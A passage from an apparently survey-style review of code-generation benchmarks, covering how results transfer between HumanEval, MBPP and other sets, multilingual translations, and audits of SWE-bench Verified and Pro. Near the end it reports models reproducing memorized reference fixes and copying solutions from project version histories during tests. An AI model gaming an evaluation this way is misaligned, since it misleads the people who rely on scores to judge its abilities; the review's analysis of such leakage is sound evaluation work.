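HumanEval can't separate these methods, and a researcher who relied on MBPP+ would choose the wrong one for CodeContests. Judging by the paper's overall scores, there were about 257 MBPP+ problems and 165 from CodeContests. Voting therefore gained about 2 problems on MBPP+ and 21 on CodeContests, so most of its benefit didn't show on the easier benchmark. EvoMem gained about 11 problems on MBPP+ and lost about 7 on CodeContests, although differences that small could be due to chance. *EVOCHAMBER*'s own method did best on CodeContests, with 35.2%.

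A method's results can differ even between HumanEval and MBPP. *Adaptive Confidence Gating in Multi-Agent Collaboration for Efficient and Optimized Code Generation* (2026) introduces DebateCoder, in which agents built on a small model debate their solutions. DebateCoder beat MapCoder on HumanEval but was only "competitive" on MBPP, and the paper suggests that MapCoder is highly optimised for patterns in MBPP. DebateCoder's other two tests, HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET, reuse the same problems.

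HumanEval problems each call for a single function, so they can't show whether a model is better at writing a class all at once or one method at a time. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* reports that on ClassEval, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once, while other models did better writing one method at a time.

### Prompting on real functions

Prompting methods often ask a model to reason before it writes code. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) has the model plan its solution with programming structures such as loops and branches. The paper tested this method on HumanEval, MBPP and MBCPP, a similar set of short C++ problems, and reported gains of up to 13.79%. The three benchmarks were closely connected, as the worked examples in the HumanEval prompts came from MBPP.

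Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested simpler prompting methods on 195 Python functions from real GitHub projects. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families, with three runs per prompt. Their published counts imply these changes from a plain prompt, in percentage points:

| Model | Two examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Right and wrong examples | Reasoning in code |
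|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 | −1.7 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Mistral 7B. This does not refute the 2023 result, which used a different, structured method that Rudyk and colleagues did not test. Adding examples of both right and wrong reasoning helped five of the six models. The benefit of two ordinary examples shrank from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o but grew slightly from Mistral 7B to Mistral Large, so better models did not always benefit less.

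Most of these changes are too small to trust individually. Even the gain of 4.3 points is only about eight functions, and Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests. They also partly repeated an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues. On the same 195 functions, GPT-4o's gain from two examples was 3.9 points in the original study and 1.3 in the repetition. That 2.6-point gap is nearly as large as the apparent difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

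### Stronger models

A method may also stop helping because the model already does what the method was meant to add. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024) found that o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 93.9% on code generation with a plain prompt. Most prompting techniques improved that score little or not at all, although they still helped GPT-4o somewhat.

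The high starting score left little room for improvement, so the techniques might still help on harder tasks. A few did improve on the plain prompt even with o1-mini, including the multi-agent method AgentCoder and LDB, which debugs a program after the model has written it.

More recent evidence comes from tasks on which models still have plenty of room to improve. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had OpenAI's models build whole programs from a specification. They compared a single agent with one that could delegate parts of the job to others. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

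The benefit was larger on hard tasks, but a cheaper method could recover much of it. In one task, the agents had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to compare outputs:

| Set-up | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, alone | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to examine the original tool first | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with delegation | 77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, alone | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with delegation | about 90% |

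The older model stopped checking its work too early, and either a short instruction or a team of agents could largely correct this. The newer model checked more on its own, so delegation added little. Lyu and colleagues found the same trend across the hard tasks, which suggests that researchers need to retest a method when a new model comes out, even on the same benchmark.

### Conclusions about scoring

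Findings about how to score code can also fail to carry over. *CodeJudge* (2024) compares text-similarity scores with test results, using a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The correlation for CodeBLEU, one of these scores, was 0.36 on the multilingual HumanEval-X but 0.17 on BigCodeBench and 0.14 on APPS.

The best text-based score also differed between benchmarks. CodeBLEU was slightly ahead of METEOR, a measure from machine translation, on HumanEval-X (0.362 against 0.357), but METEOR was clearly ahead on BigCodeBench (0.247 against 0.173). A researcher who validated CodeBLEU on HumanEval alone would overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

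### Speed, security and maintainability

All the results so far concern correctness, or how well another measure agrees with it. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard to maintain, and HumanEval, MBPP and APPS do not score any of these qualities directly.

Adding timing to an existing benchmark does not necessarily make it a test of speed. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four speed benchmarks with 1,538 tasks. Two, with 282 tasks, reuse problems from HumanEval and MBPP, and the others use LeetCode problems. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. When Le and colleagues ran each solution 30 times, the second was significantly faster in only 6.11% of tasks.

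They then inspected 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 99, the supposedly faster program had no meaningful improvement. In the other 209, it had a change that could plausibly save time, but the tests did not reveal it. Correctness tests often use small inputs, on which even a slow method finishes almost immediately. For an input of size 4, a method that takes n³ steps needs 64 and one that takes n² steps needs 16, so both finish within microseconds. At size 1,000, the first needs a thousand times as many steps as the second.

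When Le and colleagues used language models to write more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 previously inconclusive tasks showed a significant difference. Claims about code efficiency therefore need repeated measurements and tests designed to measure speed.

Security is even harder to infer from short exercises. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) reports that HumanEval and MBPP tasks typically need fewer than 20 lines of code. Most of these tasks only transform numbers, strings or lists, so a model has few chances to mishandle a password or a database query. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would handle either one safely.

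The wider literature has the same gap. Chochlov, English and Buckley (2026), in *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks*, examined 30 literature reviews published from 2017 to 2025. They concluded that accuracy looks strong on benchmarks but the evidence for it in real-world use is weak, and that the reviews under-report problems such as insecure code.

Improving correctness and improving maintainability can even require different choices. Khojah and colleagues found fewer code smells, which are signs that a program may be hard to maintain, when they asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, gave it the role of a software developer, or listed the available packages. Rudyk and colleagues report that these three techniques also made programs less likely to be correct, although the effect was not statistically significant. A researcher who looked only at pass@1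 would therefore reject all three, even though someone who cared most about readable code might keep them.

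## Datasets in other programming and human languages

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS all test Python and describe their tasks in English. To cover other languages, researchers have translated existing problems and collected new ones. Translated problems make it easy to compare languages but don't add new exercises. New problems add variety, but a gap in scores between languages may come from differences in the problems. Python scores roughly predict which models will do well in other programming languages, but they don't reliably predict how well, especially for models trained mainly on Python. Most of the evidence is academic, although Amazon and ByteDance built some of the main benchmarks.

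### How MultiPL-E translates a problem

*MultiPL-E* uses software to convert HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages, including C++, Java, Rust and less common ones such as Lua and Racket. Scoring requires only a prompt and some tests, so the software converts simple values such as numbers and lists, but not whole programs such as the reference solutions.

HumanEval's first problem, `has_close_elements`, goes through four steps on its way to Rust:

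1. The software rewrites the function header in Rust's syntax.
2. It converts the types. Python's optional type annotations describe `numbers` as a list of decimal numbers, which becomes `Vec<f64>` in Rust. Languages without declared types skip this step.
3. It turns the docstring into a Rust comment, converts the worked examples and replaces Python terms, so `True` becomes `true`.
4. It converts the input and expected output of each test and replaces Python's `assert` with the Rust equivalent.

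The results look like this (`candidate` is the tests' name for the model's function, and the dots stand for the rest of the list):

```
Python header:  def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:
Rust header:    fn has_close_elements(numbers: Vec<f64>, threshold: f64) -> bool {

Python test:    assert candidate([1.0, 2.0, ...], 0.95) == True
Rust test:      assert_eq!(candidate(vec![1.0, 2.0, ...], 0.95), true);
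```

The model completes the Rust function, and the harness compiles it and runs the tests. MultiPL-E omits three HumanEval problems because their prompts contain Python helper functions that would need a full translation, so each language has at most 161 problems.

### MBXP and HumanEval-X

Amazon's MBXP, introduced in *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, also converts prompts and tests by rule. Its software works out argument types from the tests. If an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another, the software declares it as a decimal. MBPP has only three tests per problem, so the declared type can be too narrow if all three use whole numbers.

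Some languages also need a different program structure. MBPP's `binomial_coeff` function becomes a method called `binomialCoeff` inside a Java class, because Java does not allow functions outside classes.

*CodeGeeX* instead rewrote HumanEval by hand to make HumanEval-X, following each language's naming conventions and adjusting tests where languages behave differently. For example, Python's `bin` function puts "0b" in front of a binary number and Java's equivalent does not, so the Java tests omit the prefix. This took more work per language, and HumanEval-X covers only four languages besides Python.

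| | MultiPL-E | MBXP | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | HumanEval and MBPP | MBPP | HumanEval |
| Method | Software | Software | By hand |
| Languages besides Python | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Problems per language | Up to 161, and 354–397 from MBPP | 848–974 | 164 |
| Reference solutions in each language | No | Yes, written by a model | Yes, written by people |

### What translation loses

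The Rust header above is valid, but few Rust programmers would write it that way. Every value in Rust has one owner. A function that takes a `Vec<f64>` becomes the list's new owner, so the code that called it can't use the list afterwards. `has_close_elements` only reads the list, so a programmer would normally let it borrow the data by writing `&[f64]` instead.

MultiPL-E's Rust headers use only owned values. A model can therefore score well without showing that it can design functions around borrowed data, a basic part of Rust programming that Python does not have.

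Swift shows what can go wrong with types and built-in functions. *SwiftEval*, from the software company MacPaw, gives several examples:

- One HumanEval problem asks for a number rounded to the nearest integer. Python rounds 8.5 to 8, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, but Swift rounds it to 9. MultiPL-E's Swift tests still expect Python's answer. HumanEval-X's translators noticed this difference and changed their tests.
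- One MBPP problem asks for a list to be turned into a tuple. A Swift tuple must have a set size, so no Swift program can do this for a list of any length.
- In HumanEval-XL, another translated benchmark, 27% of the Swift problems use a very general type called `AnyHashable` for their inputs. This gives up most of the benefit of Swift's type checking.
- HumanEval-XL also expects the text "none" where a Swift programmer would return `nil`, the language's own marker for a missing value.

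Correcting these problems would not make the exercises more varied. MultiPL-E's version of HumanEval has up to 2,898 combinations of exercise and language (161 × 18), but no more than 161 different exercises. Researchers who test on many translations therefore learn more about how models perform in different languages, but hardly more about how they perform on other kinds of programming.

Translation may not protect against contamination either. In Amazon's experiments, a model trained only on Java solved 20% of the Java problems in MBXP, and 36% when the prompt also contained a Python solution. A model that has memorized a HumanEval solution in Python could have a similar advantage on the Java version.

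### New problems in 40 languages

*McEval* (2024) avoids these problems by having people write new exercises for each of 40 languages. Ten software developers wrote the exercises, solutions and tests, and at least two people annotated each one. The benchmark contains about 16,000 test items, but in most the model has to explain code or fill in missing parts. About 2,000 are code generation problems, or roughly 50 per language.

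GPT-4o, the best of 23 models, averaged 65.2%. Its scores in individual languages are hard to interpret:

| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 90.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Rust | 83.0% | 71.7% | 66.0% |
| Java | 81.1% | 83.0% | 73.6% |
| Python | 76.0% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| JavaScript | 62.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| C++ | 58.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
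| Erlang | 44.0% | 38.0% | 40.0% |
| Scala | 32.0% | 66.0% | 62.0% |

GPT-4o probably wasn't better at Haskell than at Python, since far more Python code is available for training. *McEval* has different problems in each language, so the Haskell ones may be easier. A score of 65% on 50 problems also has a standard error of almost 7 points. GPT-4o's Scala score is less than half GPT-4 Turbo's, which looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a lack of ability.

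These scores are more useful for comparing models within a language than for comparing languages. Translated benchmarks are better for comparing languages, because a gap between Python and Java scores can't come from a different choice of exercises.

SwiftEval is much smaller, with 28 problems written by an experienced Swift engineer. They include practical tasks such as comparing software version numbers and building a cache with a maximum size. The published margins of error are about 4 points for scores near 50%, which is what one would get by treating all 560 programs per model (20 for each problem) as independent. Programs for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so with only 28 problems the true uncertainty is larger.

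### Issues from real projects

Other benchmarks collect tasks from software projects in each language. They follow the design of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a reported issue in an existing Python project.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, has 1,632 issues from 39 GitHub projects in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. The team looked for accepted code changes that fixed an issue and changed the project's tests. They built a working environment for each and kept changes that made at least one failing test pass without breaking others. This left 2,456 candidates, which 68 hired annotators checked for clear descriptions and adequate tests. The process took about a year.

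SWE-PolyBench, an Amazon benchmark from the same year, has 2,110 tasks from 21 projects: 1,017 in JavaScript, 729 in TypeScript, 199 in Python and 165 in Java. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) notes that SWE-PolyBench comes with an automated evaluation harness. A third benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, has only 300 tasks, but they cover nine languages and come from 42 projects.

Results in Multi-SWE-bench differ greatly between languages. The table shows results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, using an agent program called MopenHands. The Python issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a checked portion of SWE-bench. Annotators expected "hard" issues to take a person at least an hour and "medium" ones between 15 minutes and an hour.

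| Language | Issues | Share that are hard | All issues resolved | Medium issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 9% | 52.2% | 44.8% |
| Java | 128 | 28% | 21.9% | 23.1% |
| Rust | 239 | 20% | 15.9% | 13.5% |
| C++ | 129 | 33% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| C | 128 | 34% | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| Go | 428 | 31% | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 68% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 29% | 2.2% | 2.3% |

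Python leads partly because it has fewer hard issues. But even among issues of medium difficulty, the model resolved nearly twice as many in Python as in Java and over three times as many as in Rust.

The choice of projects may explain more, because one project supplies 93% of the Go issues, another supplies 78% of the TypeScript issues, and a third supplies 76% of the JavaScript issues. A low Go score might therefore mean that GitHub's command-line tool, the main Go project, is difficult, and other Go projects could give quite different results.

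The gap between Python and other languages in these results also reflects agent software that worked better for Python. ByteDance's researchers adapted three systems that had been built for Python. They found a bug in one that turned tabs into spaces and made the model's changes impossible to apply, which especially affected Go because it uses tabs for indentation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 2.2% of the TypeScript issues with MopenHands, one of the adapted systems, and 11.2% with another.

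### Do Python scores predict scores in other languages?

The clearest recent test is *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to 12 programming languages. Its main results use problems from February to May 2025, with ten runs per model. Two models with 32 billion parameters solved more than 60% of the problems in Python but less than 30% in the other languages. *Multi-LCB* attributes this gap to a lack of training in those languages. The problems are the same in every language, so harder exercises can't explain the gap, but memorised Python solutions could have contributed to it.

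Other models transfer their skills better. In 2022, MultiPL-E found that Codex did at least as well in several other languages as in Python. Amazon's experiments from the same year suggest one reason. Models trained only on Python could write working Java, but those trained only on Java could solve almost none of the Python problems. The researchers' explanation is that Python files often contain pieces of other languages, such as JavaScript for a web page, while Java files contain little Python.

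Python's usefulness as a guide also depends on whether we want to predict a model's score or its rank. SwiftEval tested 44 models that also had HumanEval scores:

| Model | HumanEval (Python) | SwiftEval (Swift) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0% | 81.3% |

GPT-4o and the Qwen model are 2 points apart on HumanEval and 49 points apart on SwiftEval. Across all 44 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.64. Besides using a different language, SwiftEval has more practical tasks and is less likely to be in training data. But some of the gap seems to come from Swift itself, since about 85% of the failed programs did not compile.

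*McEval* gives a somewhat higher figure for Rust, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the Python and Rust scores of its 23 models. It rises to 0.81 without Yi-Large-Turbo, whose score of exactly zero in Rust suggests a technical fault. As with other benchmarks, the wide range of models raises the correlation.

*McEval*'s project page also compares its results with MultiPL-E's in 11 languages. Models performed consistently on the two benchmarks in most languages, but many scored very differently in Python. *McEval* attributes this to MultiPL-E's Python tasks being simple. Contamination is another possible reason, because those tasks are the original HumanEval problems. If so, HumanEval scores would be least reliable in Python.

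Rankings of stronger models can change a lot from one programming language to another. OpenAI's o3-mini, run with one of the systems in Multi-SWE-bench, came second of nine models on the Python issues and tied for last on the Java issues. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini did well in some languages and much worse in others, while Llama3-8B was more consistent only because it scored low in every language.

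These differences persisted in late 2026. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) tests leading models, specialised methods and coding agents on 2,590 tasks from 58 projects in five languages. The best results were 71.7% for single functions, 76.7% for files and 31.0% for whole repositories. Performance varied widely between languages, and the ranking of methods changed with the language and the size of the task. A researcher who compares methods only on Python functions could therefore recommend the wrong one for another language.

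The speed of generated code shows a similar pattern. *PerfArena* (2026) ranked 13 current models by how fast their programs ran on competition problems. Claude Opus 5.5 led in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra led in all the others. The rankings for two languages had a correlation of 0.50. When the researchers shuffled the language labels within each problem, the correlation was 0.72, so the differences between languages were larger than chance would explain. A model's rank for correctness may be more stable across languages.

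There is less evidence for rarely used languages. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) summarises earlier benchmarks as showing lower scores in Rust, Julia, Haskell and Perl than in Python, Java and JavaScript, as one would expect from the amount of training data. Scores in Haskell and Rust are high on *McEval*, but the problems differ, so this doesn't refute the pattern. It does show how easily the choice of problems can hide the effect.

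Some languages are also stricter than others, so training data is not the only cause. Go had a high rate of syntax errors in the *CodeGeeX* experiments, partly because a Go program with an unused variable or import won't compile, even if its algorithm is right.

### Human languages

English also dominates, with 85.9% of code benchmarks using it. A programmer who writes requests in another human language may get worse code from the same model, and an English benchmark would not show this.

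*HumanEval-XL* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how the human language of a prompt affects results. It presents the same 80 HumanEval problems in every combination of 23 human languages and 12 programming languages, giving 22,080 prompts. Researchers can therefore change the human language while keeping the task and programming language fixed.

mHumanEval (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2025) has the task descriptions of HumanEval's 164 problems in 204 human languages, which makes 33,456 prompts. In the main version, they all ask for Python. Most of the prompts are machine translations, and expert translators provided versions in 15 languages.

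Machine translation makes low scores hard to interpret. If a model does badly in a language with little online text, the model may not understand the language, or the translation may be wrong. Both problems are likely to occur in the same languages. Comparing results for the machine and expert translations in the 15 languages can help to separate the two.

High scores can also mislead, because each function's English name has to stay in the prompt for the tests to work. A model that cannot read the description of `has_close_elements` might still guess the task from the name and the two worked examples. Scores on these benchmarks may understate how much a model would struggle with a request written entirely in another language.

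Two projects from summer 2026 do more than score models on translations of HumanEval. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) combines a benchmark of prompts in several languages with a study of code quality. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks that reflect a particular language, region and culture. Translated English exercises would probably not reflect these differences.

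### More benchmarks than users

Researchers who work with C, C++, JavaScript or Rust have far more choice than they did in 2022. The early options were mostly translated Python exercises, and neither MBXP nor HumanEval-X included Rust. McEval added original exercises in all four languages in 2024. Multi-SWE-bench then added 356 issues in JavaScript, 257 in C and C++, and 239 in Rust. SWE-bench Multilingual also covers all four languages. Less popular languages have gained less. Of the 27 code benchmarks reviewed in SwiftEval, only four supported Swift, all through translation.

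Academic use has not kept up with this growth. In Rasheed and colleagues' review, only about a fifth of benchmark uses involved a dataset that wasn't Python-only, and each multilingual dataset had a smaller share than that.

Practical difficulties probably explain some of this. A study in 12 languages needs 12 sets of compilers and libraries, and there may be few published scores to compare its results with. *CodeGeeX*, for example, had to include new tests of five other models because earlier work had tested them only on the Python version of HumanEval.

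AI laboratories have at least some interest in wider coverage. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on HumanEval and MBPP, and also on HumanEval-X and a Chinese version of MBPP. By August 2026, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a later model in the Intern series, was using SWE-bench Multilingual. The two reports show a move from translated exercises to issues in real projects, but they come from one series, so they can't show how common this is.

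## The move to repository-level tasks

Leading AI laboratories now test coding models mainly on repository-level tasks, in which a model must change or extend an existing software project. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer include HumanEval and MBPP in their main published coding results, though academic researchers still use both. At first the laboratories mostly switched to one new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which turned out to have faulty tests and leaked solutions too. In 2026 they spread their testing over more benchmarks, but the results cost more to produce and depend heavily on the software around the model. Much of this evidence comes from the laboratories themselves, which have a commercial interest in how their models compare.

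### From a GitHub issue to a test

When users of a GitHub project find a bug or want a new feature, they can describe it in a post called an issue. A developer who resolves the issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code. If the pull request includes tests, a benchmark can use the issue as the task description, the change as a reference solution, and the tests to check other solutions.

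Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned these records into a benchmark in three steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests.
3. They ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed cases with installation or runtime errors.

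This left 2,294 tasks, or about one for every 39 pull requests. One of them comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to the issue, Django's `authenticate` function should not query the database when there is no username. The accepted fix adds two lines just before the query:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The model receives the issue and the whole project as it was before the fix. It has to find the right place in the code and produce a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The evaluation harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the model has not broken anything else.

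| | HumanEval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | An exercise written for the benchmark | An issue and its accepted fix |
| Description | Function header and docstring | Issue text, 195 words on average |
| Existing code | Usually none | 3,010 files on average, not counting tests |
| Where to write | Directly below the header | The model has to find out |
| Output | One function | A patch to the project |
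| Size of the reference solution | One short function | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average |
| Tests | 7.7 on average | 121 on average |
| Rule for success | All tests pass | The patch applies and all tests pass |

The large number of tests in SWE-bench is a little misleading, because most of them check that existing features still work. In 60% of tasks, only one test checks the fix itself.

In the first results, Claude 2, the best model, solved only 1.96% of the tasks. Models in 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose files for them. In almost half of the tasks, a search that returned up to 27,000 tokens of code missed every file that the original fix had changed. But even when Claude 2 received exactly the right files, it solved only 4.8% of the tasks. The format of the patches was also a problem. With the keyword search, the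 harness could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches.

### What laboratories report now

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, in August 2024. It became a standard measure in announcements of leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

By June 2026, HumanEval and MBPP had no section of their own in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Neither benchmark appeared in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 or in the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same month. The table below also includes the shorter list on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

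| Model and month (2026) | Main coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | SWE-bench Verified, Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal; Terminal-Bench 2.1; FrontierCode; FrontierSWE; ProgramBench; CursorBench |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal; DeepSWE; FrontierCode; FrontierSWE v2; Terminal-Bench 4.0; CursorBench |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0; DeepSWE; FrontierCode 1.1; internal database tasks; Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index |
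| Claude Fable 5.2, November | FrontierCode 2.0; FrontierSWE v2 |

These documents show that the two companies had dropped HumanEval and MBPP by mid-2026, but not exactly when. The change probably came earlier, as SWE-bench Verified spread after August 2024. SWE-bench Verified then went through the same cycle of adoption and abandonment much faster. Anthropic still included a section on it in June 2026 but not in September.

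In Cao and colleagues' catalogue, the project-level share of new code benchmarks also rose, from 17% in 2024 (35 of 210) to 31% in 2025 (97 of 316).

Academic practice has changed less. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, is typical of the papers that still rely on short exercises. It tests five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading laboratories' models. Xue and colleagues likewise used HumanEval and MBPP to test small models in September. Some academic groups have moved to whole projects, as the *PolyCodeEval* benchmark shows, but nobody has counted how many.

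### How SWE-bench Verified was checked

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The model is given a bug report about a function that ignores one of its settings. To pass, it has to make the function produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers agreed on later, in a discussion the model can't see.

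For the new version, 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to exclude a task, and the process removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which could explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

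### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), even though all of the tasks had passed the review in 2024.

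In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

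If no model could solve any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. Models do solve some of them, which is also suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

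OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about each task and test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one Django task, with the correct line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

This is good evidence of leakage, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that had leaked, so we can't calculate how much it raised scores. Jimenez and colleagues looked for a related effect in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on issues resolved before 2023 as on later ones. By 2026 the benchmark had been public for more than two years, and every leading model could have trained on it.

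The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that reject correct solutions but was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong ones. The number of false positives in SWE-bench Verified could therefore be higher than the audit indicates. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

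### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages, drawn from both public and private projects. Models with almost equal scores on Verified could be far apart on Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 80% on Verified and 55.6% on Pro, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and 45.9%, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*.

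SWE-bench Pro was designed to be harder, so the drop in Opus 4.5's score can't establish Clauday's claim that leakage accounts for half of the model's apparent skill. Differences in agent software may also explain part of the gap between the two models.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%), GPT-5.5 (58.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2%), according to Anthropic's figures, as reprinted by Vellum.

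OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date as 8 July. The reason was a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately:

| | AI agents with a human researcher | Five engineers per task |
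|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests too weak, as the main fault | 4.1% of all tasks | 9.4% of all tasks |

The other broken tasks had tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, or misleading instructions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

OpenAI had a reason to play down a benchmark on which a rival was more than 20 points ahead. But a separate audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews give similar figures, 23% and 25%, when tasks whose main fault is weak tests are left out.

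Fable 5's record score of 80.3% amounts to 587 of the 731 tasks. A model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests would have passed 551 by the engineers' count, or 561 by the agents' count. Fable 5 must therefore have solved at least 36 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair by the first count, or at least 26 by the second.

The model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have already known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories during the test.

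### Fresh tasks

Jimenez and colleagues expected that researchers could keep SWE-bench current because their method needs little human work and applies to almost any Python project. According to Kadam, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks, which guards against leakage as LiveCodeBench's dated problems do.

A result from computer security suggests that models can score much lower on new tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a new version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder, so leakage may not explain the whole fall.

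New tasks from GitHub solve only the problem of leakage. Developers write tests to check their own change, and issues often leave out what the people involved already know. Automatically collected tasks will therefore continue to have tests that are too strict and descriptions that are too vague.

After its second audit, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. OpenAI made HumanEval this way in 2021, though the new tasks would have to be far larger.

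### Whether concentration has only moved

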